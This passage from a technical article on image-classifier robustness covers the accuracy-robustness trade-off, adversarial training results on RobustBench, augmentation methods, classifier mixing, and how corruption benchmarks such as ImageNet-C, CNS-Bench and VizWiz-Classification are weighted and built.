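When *p* is 95%, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 19% of attacked inputs right, and one with 96% clean accuracy can get at most 76% right.

The factor of 19 arises because the classifier can't distinguish most attacked inputs from a small share of clean ones. On most attacked inputs, the first feature points to the right class and the weak features point to the wrong one. Such an input looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier has to give the same answer to both, so it gets one right and the other wrong. The first feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs and right on 95% of attacked ones, so each point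 of clean accuracy the classifier gives up on these inputs gains it 19 points under attack. More training data wouldn't change this, because the limit holds even when the distribution is known perfectly.

Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar on real images with *adversarial training*. Each training step searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's loss, then updates the model on the changed images. With few training images, the method improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As the number of training images grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models did worse on clean images than normally trained models.

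### Natural error and boundary error

An attack can leave a model with a wrong answer for two reasons. The model may have been wrong before the attack, or it may have been right about an input so close to its decision boundary (where its answer changes) that a small alteration was enough to push the input across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the frequencies of these two cases the *natural error* and the *boundary error*. No input can be in both cases, so the error under attack is exactly their sum:

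$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

This gives another way to write the crossover formula. If an adversary attacks a share α of the inputs, a model's total error is $R_{\text{nat}} + \alpha R_{\text{bdy}}$. The natural error counts in full whatever the share, and the boundary error counts only in proportion to the attacks. So for a standard model A and a more robust model B,

$$\alpha^* = \frac{R_{\text{nat}}(B) - R_{\text{nat}}(A)}{R_{\text{bdy}}(A) - R_{\text{bdy}}(B)}$$

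The crossover share is the natural error that robust training adds, divided by the boundary error that it removes.

Zhang and colleagues used the split to design a training method called TRADES. It minimises the sum of two penalties, one for wrong answers on clean inputs and one for any difference between the model's output on a clean input and its output on the worst nearby alteration of that input. A setting λ controls the balance, so the method can produce models ranging from accurate but fragile to robust but less accurate.

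They also give an even simpler example than the one with weak features. Inputs are points on a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between the two classes, and an adversary can move any point by up to ε. The best classifier for clean inputs gets all of them right, but it gets every attacked input wrong because the adversary can move any point across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it is the better choice when the adversary attacks more than half of the inputs.

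Both examples rely on a powerful adversary. In the striped example, an attack can move a point into a stripe where the other answer is correct. In the weak-feature example, even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would choose the wrong class if they didn't know about the attack. By contrast, people can still see what a photograph shows after the usual attacks. So the examples prove that a trade-off can exist, but not that one exists for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on a particular benchmark, but they argue that current models may still depend on fragile features and will lose accuracy when training removes them.

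### What adversarial training costs

RobustBench has a leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. An adversary may change each colour value in a photograph by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The leaderboard measures accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a set of attacks, some of which use full knowledge of the model. If someone finds a stronger attack, its result replaces AutoAttack's. The leaderboard listed 99 models in April 2026. The table shows an ordinary network and four adversarially trained ones: an early model by Madry and colleagues, the original TRADES model, and two newer models that the leaderboard lists under the names Wang and Bartoldson.

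| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | Crossover with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.0 | – |
| Madry, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 14.8% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92 | 53.08 | 15.7% |
| Wang, 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 2.1% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 1.5% |

Each crossover share is the fraction of attacked inputs at which two models have the same overall error, with the attack designed for whichever model is in use. TRADES raises the natural error by 9.9 points, from 5.2% to 15.1%, and lowers the boundary error by 62.9 points, from 94.8% to 31.8%. Natural error counts on every input, but boundary error counts only on attacked ones, so the crossover is 9.9 divided by 62.9, or 15.7%.

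The clean loss has shrunk from almost ten points to about one, and larger models and more data seem to be the main reasons. Wang's model used 50 million synthetic training images, and Bartoldson's used 300 million and a larger network. These models also differ from the early ones in other ways, but some leaderboard entries come from the same paper and allow a closer comparison. For example, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained a large network, WideResNet-70-16, with and without extra unlabelled images. The extra images raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its attacked accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The crossover with the standard model fell from about 14% to 5%.

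Size alone did much less. Without the extra images, a smaller network from the same paper, WideResNet-34-20, was slightly better than WideResNet-70-16 on clean images (85.64%) and almost as good on attacked ones (56.82%). But size helped when there was more training data. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which added a million synthetic images, clean accuracy rose from 83.53% for a small ResNet-18 variant to 87.33% for WideResNet-28-10 and 88.54% for WideResNet-70-16, and attacked accuracy rose as well. An even larger network, WideResNet-106-16, was no more accurate on clean images than WideResNet-70-16.

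The standard network in the table is also fairly weak. Standard training benefits from larger models and more data too. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) got 98.50% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-152 pretrained on a much larger set of photographs. If this network's attacked accuracy is zero, as is typical of standard networks, its crossover with Bartoldson's model is at about 6%, four times the figure in the table.

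The loss in clean accuracy is also larger on a harder task. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, and the model with the highest attacked accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard correctly classifies 75.22% of clean images and 42.66% of attacked ones. Bai and colleagues' standard ResNet-152 correctly classifies 91.38% of clean images and 0% of attacked ones. The robust model is 16 points behind on clean images, and the two models have equal overall accuracy when about 27% of the test images are attacked.

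### Augmentation can be free

*Data augmentation* means adding altered copies of the training inputs. The alterations are usually random, not the worst an adversary could find. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) compares several kinds of augmentation on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. It reports the average error on corrupted images without dividing by AlexNet's errors, so the crossover formula applies directly.

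| Training of a ResNet-18 | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.2 | 49.9 |
| AugMix | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| AugMix, then contrast changes | 11.8 | 39.1 |
| AugMix, then noise and blur | 13.2 | 32.5 |

AugMix applies random sequences of simple operations, such as rotating an image or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original image. It also trains the network to give similar outputs for the original and altered versions. In this experiment it lowered the error on both clean and corrupted images, so the network trained with AugMix ranks above the standard network at every mix of the two.

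Further training with noise and blur cut the corrupted error by another 8.4 points but raised the clean error by 1.4, so the resulting model beats AugMix only when more than about 14% of inputs are corrupted. Saikia and colleagues explain this trade-off in terms of spatial frequency. Ordinary networks rely heavily on high-frequency detail, such as fine textures and sharp edges, which noise and blur damage. Training on noisy and blurred images makes a network rely less on this detail, even though it is informative in clean photographs. Similarly, the classifier in the artificial task had to give up the weak features to become robust.

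Contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies, meaning broad areas of light and dark. Training on images with altered contrast reduced errors on fog, frost and brightness changes without raising the clean error, but it increased errors on blur. So how much augmentation reduces clean accuracy depends on which features the alterations make unreliable and how much the network relies on those features for clean inputs.

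On the full ImageNet, AugMix lowered the clean error of a ResNet-50 from 23.9% to 22.5% and its mCE from 76.7 to 65.3. Adding DeepAugment, which alters images by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly disturbed weights, lowered the mCE to 53.6 but raised the clean error to 24.2%, slightly above that of standard training. Adversarial training, which is meant to protect against attacks, gave a ResNet-50 a clean error of 46.2% and an mCE of 94.0, both worse than with standard training, so it did not improve overall robustness to corruptions such as fog and noise.

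Real bad weather gave a similar result for augmentation. Saikia and colleagues cut out the objects in road photographs and tested ResNet-50 networks on them. Compared with ordinary augmentation, AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced the error from 5.3% to 4.9% in clear weather and from 23.5% to 16.4% in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. (The clear and bad-weather photographs came from different datasets, so weather isn't the only difference between them.)

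### Combining a standard and a robust classifier

Instead of choosing between two models, one can run both and combine their outputs. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take a weighted average of the probabilities that a standard network *g* and a robust network *h* assign to each class *i*:

$$(1-m)\,g_i(x) + m\,h_i(x)$$

The combined classifier predicts the class with the highest average. The weight *m* is a setting of this classifier and is unrelated to the share of corrupted inputs.

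This works because the robust network is more confident in some cases than in others. Take *m* = 0.6, which gives the standard network a weight of 0.4. Under attack, the standard network may put all its probability on a wrong class, but that adds at most 0.4 to the class's mixed score. The robust network can overcome this if it gives the right class a probability at least 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, higher than the wrong one. In an experiment with two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, when the robust network classified attacked images correctly, the right class had a median lead of 0.93 over the next class.

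On clean images, the robust network is much less confident in its mistakes. Its average lead for the wrong class was only 0.43, which its weight reduces to 0.26. When the standard network was right, its average lead was 0.98, which its weight reduces to 0.39. The standard network can therefore often correct the robust network's mistakes on clean images despite its smaller weight. As *m* passed 0.5, accuracy under an attack on the whole combination rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust network achieved alone, and clean accuracy then fell only slowly.

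Adaptive smoothing, the later method from Bai, Anderson and colleagues, adds a third network that sets *m* separately for each input, giving the robust network more weight when the input looks attacked. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists this combination at 85.21% clean and 38.72% attacked accuracy. It also lists MixedNUTS, a different way of combining a standard and a robust network, at 83.08% and 41.80%. With these two available, the best choice on CIFAR-100 changes three times as attacks become more common:

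| Share of inputs attacked | Best model |
|---|---|
| Below 14% | Standard ResNet-152 |
| 14% to 41% | Adaptive smoothing |
| 41% to 90% | MixedNUTS |
| Above 90% | Robust WideResNet-70-16 |

The robust network would lead once 27% of inputs were attacks if the combinations were excluded, but with them included it leads only when almost every input is an attack. The combinations also do much better than choosing between the two networks at random, with fixed odds, for each input. If those odds were set to match the clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing, random choice would classify only about 16% of attacked images correctly.

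The third network is a possible weak point, because it has to recognise attacks. Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with an earlier robust network that had 36.98% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they trained the third network on a weaker type of attack, the combined model had 40.04% accuracy under that type but only 23.54% under AutoAttack. Training on attacks from AutoAttack raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.94% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.99% to 80.90%, so some of the trade-off between the two returned. An attack unlike those used in training could reduce accuracy below the leaderboard figures.

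Combining networks also helps with ordinary corruptions. Saikia and colleagues averaged the outputs of two networks, one trained to withstand high-frequency corruptions (16.0% clean error and 31.5% corrupted error) and the other low-frequency corruptions (11.8% and 39.1%). The average had errors of 11.7% and 25.9%, both lower than either network achieved alone. Part of the gain comes simply from using two networks. A pair of AugMix networks without this specialised training had errors of 10.9% and 39.1%, and would have the lower overall error if fewer than about 6% of images were corrupted.

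### Whether rare attacks should count

Saikia and colleagues argue that a gain in robustness must not reduce clean accuracy, because most inputs in ordinary use are clean. They don't measure this, but it is plausible for many uses. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that if an attack is very unlikely and a mistake under attack would do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. According to Bai and colleagues, the loss of clean accuracy is an important reason practitioners are reluctant to use robust models.

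Even a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs matters when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack, then out of a million inputs, the standard WideResNet gets about 11,000 more clean ones right than Bartoldson's model, while Bartoldson's model gets 737 more attacked ones right. Bartoldson's model would be worth using only if a mistake on an attacked input did at least about 15 times as much harm as a mistake on a clean one.

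This calculation is flawed because it treats the share of attacked inputs as independent of the model. Carlini and colleagues expect people to attack a system as long as they benefit from its mistakes, and give spam, malware and advertisements that slip past an ad-blocker as examples. They also expect attackers to adapt to the particular defence. The share of attacked inputs then depends on which model is in use, so the two models in a comparison may face different shares.

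Suppose that 1% of inputs are attacks while Bartoldson's model is in use (the attack rates in this example are invented). The standard model would score 93.8% and Bartoldson's 93.5%, so the operator switches to the standard model. Attackers notice that their attacks now always work, and the rate rises to 3%. The standard model's score drops to 91.9%, well below that of the model it replaced. The operator had counted the attacks accurately, but they were rare partly because the robust model made them less rewarding.

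The strength of this reply depends on how much a robust model discourages attackers. An attacked accuracy of 73.71% means the attack fails on about three images in four. But a spammer who can try five different images, each with the same independent chance of success, would get at least one past the model 78% of the time. Attackers also don't have to limit themselves to small changes in colour values, and Carlini and colleagues call that restriction highly limited as a description of real threats. But they think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, which counts against the standard model.

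The motive to attack also varies. Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs, although researchers often use this example. Spammers profit whenever a spam filter fails, so the filter's past attack rate doesn't reliably predict the rate a weaker model would face. Fog and sensor noise don't become more common because a model handles them badly, so their measured frequency can go directly into the crossover formula. The argument from rarity holds for them, though augmentation often lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

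## How corrupted test sets are built and averaged

The crossover formula uses a single number for accuracy on corrupted inputs. That number is an average over several types and severities of corruption, and someone has to choose the weights. Changing them can reorder models even when every test input is corrupted, as it did with RegNet and SqueezeNet.

### The mix inside ImageNet-C

The 15 types of corruption in Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C fall into four groups. Three types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), and four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The last four are contrast changes, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

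All 15 corruption types count equally, so noise makes up 20% of the test and blur about 27%. Level 5 damage is as common as level 1. The headline score includes no clean images, so its corrupted share in the crossover formula is 100%. Researchers report clean error separately.

The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image labeled as having Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Some researchers apply the corruptions in memory instead, which can change the results, especially for noise and other fine-grained corruptions.

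One of Hendrycks and Dietterich's failed experiments shows how the mix of corruptions affects whether a method looks useful. They ran a noise-removal program on the images before giving them to a ResNet-50, and the network's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute this to the program also removing fine detail from images that had no noise. Any gain on the three types of noise was smaller than the losses on the other twelve types of corruption. Someone whose only problem was a noisy sensor would want to see the noise results separately before rejecting the program.

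### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

Write $E_{s,c}(f)$ for the fraction of images that model *f* gets wrong when they have corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error for that type is

$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

and the mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

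The division changes how much each type counts. AlexNet's error was 92.3% on impulse noise but 56.5% on brightness, so a one-point cut in a model's error on brightness lowers its mCE 1.6 times as much as a one-point cut on impulse noise. The table gives the weight that each score puts on a point of error, calculated from AlexNet's error rates and scaled so that the 15 weights add up to 100%. (The last column is for a variant of the score that comes next.)

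| Corruption | Plain average | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 6.7% | 9.1% | 15.7% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 6.7% | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.7% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Impulse noise | 6.7% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| All three types of noise | 20.0% | 17.2% | 13.2% |

These weights can change which model ranks first. In an invented example, the reference network gets 50% of dimmed images and 90% of noisy images wrong. Model A gets 30% and 80% wrong, and model B gets 40% and 68% wrong. B has the lower average error rate (54% against 55%), but A has the lower, and so better, mCE (74.4 against 77.8), because A's lead is on dimmed images, where the reference network makes fewer mistakes.

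The choice of baseline can change the order of the models. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even one that gets everything wrong, and any baseline does put models on a common scale. But a baseline that is always wrong gives the plain average, which would put B first in the example. If ResNet-50 were the baseline, a point of error on brightness would count 2.4 times as much as a point on impulse noise. In practice the effect is often small. For example, the seven networks in the earlier ImageNet-C table rank the same by mCE as by plain corrupted error.

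### Measuring the fall instead of the errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each model's clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})\big)}$$

The average over the 15 types is the *relative mCE*. It measures how much worse a model gets when the images are damaged. For three of the seven networks, it gives exactly the opposite order to the mCE:

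| Network | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Rise (points) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 78.9 | 35.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 66.9 | 36.7 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61.0 | 37.1 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on clean images and on every one of the 15 corruptions, yet ResNet-18 has the better relative mCE. AlexNet, which has the most clean errors of all seven networks, has the best relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the progress on corrupted images between AlexNet and the ResNets came from better overall accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

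That is a reasonable reading of the rises in the table, but the relative mCE is a bad guide to choosing a model. If a network made more mistakes on clean images and nothing else changed, its relative mCE would improve, even though its accuracy would not improve on any mixture of clean and corrupted images.

### Corruptions that overlap

If a network that copes with Gaussian noise nearly always copes with shot noise too, a test that includes both is partly counting the same ability twice. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens in ImageNet-C. For each pair of corruptions, they compared three copies of the same network. The standard copy trained on clean images only. Copy $m_1$ trained on a half-and-half mixture of clean images and images with corruption $c_1$, and copy $m_2$ did the same with $c_2$.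 They defined $R_c(m)$ as a network's accuracy on images with corruption *c*, divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap of the two corruptions is then

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}(m_1)-R_{c_2}(\text{std})}{R_{c_2}(m_2)-R_{c_2}(\text{std})} + \frac{R_{c_1}(m_2)-R_{c_1}(\text{std})}{R_{c_1}(m_1)-R_{c_1}(\text{std})}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the share of the benefit of training on one corruption that a network gets by training on the other instead. In an invented example, a standard network keeps 40% of its clean accuracy on blurred images, a network trained on blur keeps 80%, and a network trained on noise keeps 50%. Training on blur adds 40 points and training on noise adds 10, so the first fraction is 0.25. If training on blur gives 35% of the benefit of training on noise, the second fraction is 0.35, and the overlap is the average of the two fractions,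 0.30.

The three types of noise, the four types of blur, and pixelation overlapped most with the rest of the benchmark. These eight types make up 53% of ImageNet-C, so a training method that helps with fine texture damage can do well on the benchmark without helping much with anything else. Laugros and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with four that other researchers had trained for robustness. The scores below are average corruption errors, so lower is better. The column for all 15 types is the weighted average of the two before it.

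| Training | 8 overlapping types | Other 7 types | All 15 types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 77.3 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 69.6 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 65.5 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 63.7 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60.9 | 60 | 72 |

Stylized-ImageNet is a set of training photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks. ANT adds noise during training and keeps adjusting its pattern to cause as many mistakes as possible. ANT beats AugMix by six points on the eight overlapping corruption types and loses by three on the other seven. The two methods tie when the eight types have a third of the weight, by the same arithmetic as for a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. ImageNet-C gives the eight types more than half the weight, so ANT comes out ahead.

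The last two columns show results for corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15. "Border" covers the edges of an image with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere inside it. DeepAugment, the best of the five on ImageNet-C, is the worst on both, behind even the standard network. AugMix would overtake DeepAugment if these two corruptions made up about a third of the score.

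Laugros and colleagues call ImageNet-C unbalanced because, they argue, coping with blur is no more valuable than coping with changes in brightness. But for a particular use, coping with blur may be more valuable. In a collection of phone photographs discussed at the end of this section, blur is about eight times as common as overexposure. The overlap score is a good way to identify what a benchmark emphasises, but judging whether that emphasis is right requires some knowledge of the inputs a model will get.

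Balance may still be a sensible default when nobody has that knowledge. In a follow-up, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same researchers sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by how they overlapped and measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on each corruption. Losses on two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories.

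They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random from these categories and measured how well losses on each one correlated with losses on five sets of undamaged but unusual pictures, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles. For benchmarks with six corruptions, the average correlation rose from 0.67 when the corruptions came from two categories to 0.72 when they came from all six. With 18 corruptions, three from each category, it reached 0.75. ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which tests stability under small changes, averaged about 0.70 or less.

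The exception was ImageNet-V2, whose photographs were collected the same way as the original ImageNet's. Both existing benchmarks tracked accuracy losses on it better than the balanced ones did (correlations above 0.85, compared with 0.79), and Laugros and colleagues don't know why. They also measure robustness as a fall in accuracy, which they acknowledge is fair only when models have comparable clean accuracy. They say their models do, but the 21 models range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained on extra data, so differences in clean accuracy could account for some of the correlations.

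### Training that resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that leaving out the exact corruptions isn't enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with various simple alterations, then tested them on motion blur, which none had seen. Training on shifted, rotated or sheared images greatly reduced errors, but training on colour changes didn't. The training method blended several altered copies of each picture, and a blend of slightly shifted copies looks much like a blurred picture.

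To measure this kind of resemblance, they passed images through a network before and after an alteration *t*, and recorded the average change φ(*t*) in the network's last hidden layer. The distance between a set of training alterations *A* and a corruption *C* is

$$d(A,C) = \min_{a\in A}\big\lVert \varphi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[\varphi(c)]\big\rVert$$

Mintun and colleagues measure the distance from a corruption to the most similar training alteration. They use the minimum distance instead of an average because a network seems to need only a few similar examples to handle a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 sets of training alterations, they found a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness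 among the exceptions.

If resemblance explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, that progress should shrink on corruptions that look different from ImageNet-C's. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, missing squares in a checkerboard pattern and the distortion of light through rippling water. They adjusted the severities until a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error as on ImageNet-C. The error rates below are not divided by AlexNet's.

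| Training of a ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error (%) | Error on the new corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cuts the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new corruptions. AutoAugment, which uses combinations of alterations chosen to improve clean accuracy, is 5.7 points behind Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C and 0.9 points ahead on the new set. AutoAugment is therefore the better of the two only if corruptions like the new ones make up more than about 86% of the corrupted images.

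On a CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, the same two methods tie at about 46%. Nearly all of Patch Gaussian's deficit on the new CIFAR-10 corruptions comes from one type, the coloured fringes that a poor lens produces. Its error on these is 59.5%, compared with 31.8% for AutoAugment. The two methods' averages on the other nine types are almost identical, so the benchmark would have shown no reversal without the fringes.

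ANT and AugMix also swap ranks here, but this is weaker evidence because ANT leads on ImageNet-C by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between repeated AugMix runs. The ANT network also came from another research group that used different training settings.

To check whether the new corruptions are harder for robust networks of any kind, Mintun and colleagues tested five models that don't rely mainly on data augmentation. They found no consistent decline, and three of the five did better on the new set, by 2 to 3.5 points. But resemblance between training images and test corruptions doesn't explain all the results. Training on repainted photographs lost much of its advantage on the new set, although the repainted pictures don't look like any of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps with fine-grained damage, which is less common in their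 set.

### Models trained on the web

It is hard to keep blurred and compressed images out of a training set of billions of web pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such data, and that scores on ImageNet-C are approaching their ceiling. It proposes a replacement with six new types of distortion and includes results from human participants for comparison.

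The scores of recent models fit the second half of that argument. If DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 was calculated relative to AlexNet and is similar across corruption types, DINOv3 gets roughly 15% of corrupted photographs wrong, compared with 11.6% of clean ones. ResNet-50's error rate was 37 points higher on corrupted photographs than on clean ones.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. ImageNet-C can't show that a model copes with unfamiliar damage if the model has already seen millions of blurred photographs. But someone who runs a photo app and expects blurred pictures only needs to know how many of them the model gets right, whether or not it was trained on blurred photographs. The crossover formula also uses only the accuracy. New distortions are better for testing how a model handles unfamiliar damage, but a distortion that is rare even in a web-scale training set may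 also be rare among a user's inputs. It should then have little weight in a score meant to predict performance on those inputs.

### Damage of continuous severity

Artificial noise and blur are easy to produce but don't cover changes such as snow settling on an object. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated their test pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image matching a text description. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 kinds of change, they trained a small set of additional weights that push the generated picture in one direction, for example towards heavy snow. If θ stands for the generator's ordinary weights, the altered generator uses

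$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}$$

where *s* is the severity, which can take any value. They left the additional weights off for the first quarter of the generation process, when the layout of the picture forms, so that the same object stays in the same position as the snow gets heavier. Six of the changes are kinds of weather or airborne dust, and eight are styles such as cartoon, tattoo and painting. The published test has about 32,000 pictures at each of six severities.

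Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. Some pairs change order as severity rises, even in the average over all 14 changes:

| Accuracy (%) at severity | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 89 |
| DeiT3-H | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 81 | 89 |
| CLIP ViT-L (336) | 88 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 87 |

ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-H have equal averages, but ConvNeXt-B is slightly ahead on mild changes and slightly behind on strong ones. CLIP, a model trained on web pictures and their captions, is five points behind ConvNeXt-B on the mildest changes and four points ahead on the strongest. A user who expects only light snow should choose a different model from one who expects blizzards, but the published average is the same for both.

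The CLIP result needs some caution because CLIP helped filter the test pictures. Generators sometimes produce pictures that no longer show the intended object, so Dünkel and colleagues ran four automatic checks that used CLIP and DINOv2, and discarded any picture flagged by two of the checks. In a test against human labels, this filter removed 88% of the bad pictures but also 12% of the good ones. Those good pictures were probably ones that CLIP or DINOv2 handled poorly, so removing them would make the test easier for those two models. The ResNet-50 that flagged ImageNet's label errors raises the same concern. The comparison between ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-H isn't affected in the same way, because the filter used neither model.

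The type of image change also affects which models swap places in the ranking. Dünkel and colleagues ranked different architectures by how far their accuracy fell. The order stayed the same at every severity of the cartoon style, but for the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the others at low severity and more at high severity. The order also changed for contrast, one of ImageNet-C's own corruptions, across the seven severity levels they tested.

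These rankings are based on the fall in accuracy, so they have the same limitation as the relative mCE. At every severity, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy averaged over all the changes was at least as high as that of DeiT3-B, a smaller model in the same family as DeiT3-H. But Dünkel and colleagues describe DeiT3-B as more robust because its relative error is lower (0.61 versus 0.69).

In the cartoon results, many models begin to fail abruptly at a severity of about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the models may be predicting "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's classes. If so, the test counts a defensible answer as wrong, because a strong enough change of style can change the correct answer.

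### Flaws that arose in use

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, by Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, describes a test whose mix of clean and corrupted images arose naturally, unlike the mixes chosen for the tests above. The test, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 phone photographs taken by blind people, from the same collection as the image-quality study in the first section. Crowdworkers marked which of 200 ImageNet categories each photograph showed, and a model's answer counts as correct if it names any category marked for that photograph.

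Most of the photographs also have labels for flaws. Bad framing affects 3,755 of them, blur 2,528, rotation 1,112, overexposure 320, underexposure 287 and obstruction 169. ImageNet-C includes neither bad framing nor rotation, and noise, which makes up a fifth of ImageNet-C, has no label of its own here.

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari kept a photograph only if at least two of the five people who described it mentioned one of the chosen categories. This rule excluded pictures too damaged to describe, so the mix isn't entirely natural, and the test is probably easier than the photographs the app actually receives.

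Among 90 models tested on both datasets, a ten-point gain on ImageNet-C corresponded to a gain of only about 5.6 points on the flawed VizWiz photographs. For blur alone, the corresponding gain was 4.2 points. Models trained specifically to resist corruption did no better on VizWiz than their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would predict. A later section covers this comparison, called effective robustness.

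The table shows the five models, out of 100, with the highest overall accuracy. The next paragraphs explain the recalculation in the last column.

| Model | Clean (%) | Flawed, as published (%) | Overall (%) | Flawed, weighted by frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO-d5 | 59.7 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.0 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| ViT-L | 56.2 | 46.8 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 51.7 | 48.3 |
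| ViT-B | 54.9 | 44.6 | 51.6 | 47.2 |

In the published figures, ResNeXt-101 ranks second on corrupted photographs but fourth overall. ConvNeXt-B scores 1.2 points higher than ResNeXt-101 on clean photographs and 1.2 points lower on corrupted ones, so the two should tie when half of the photographs are corrupted.

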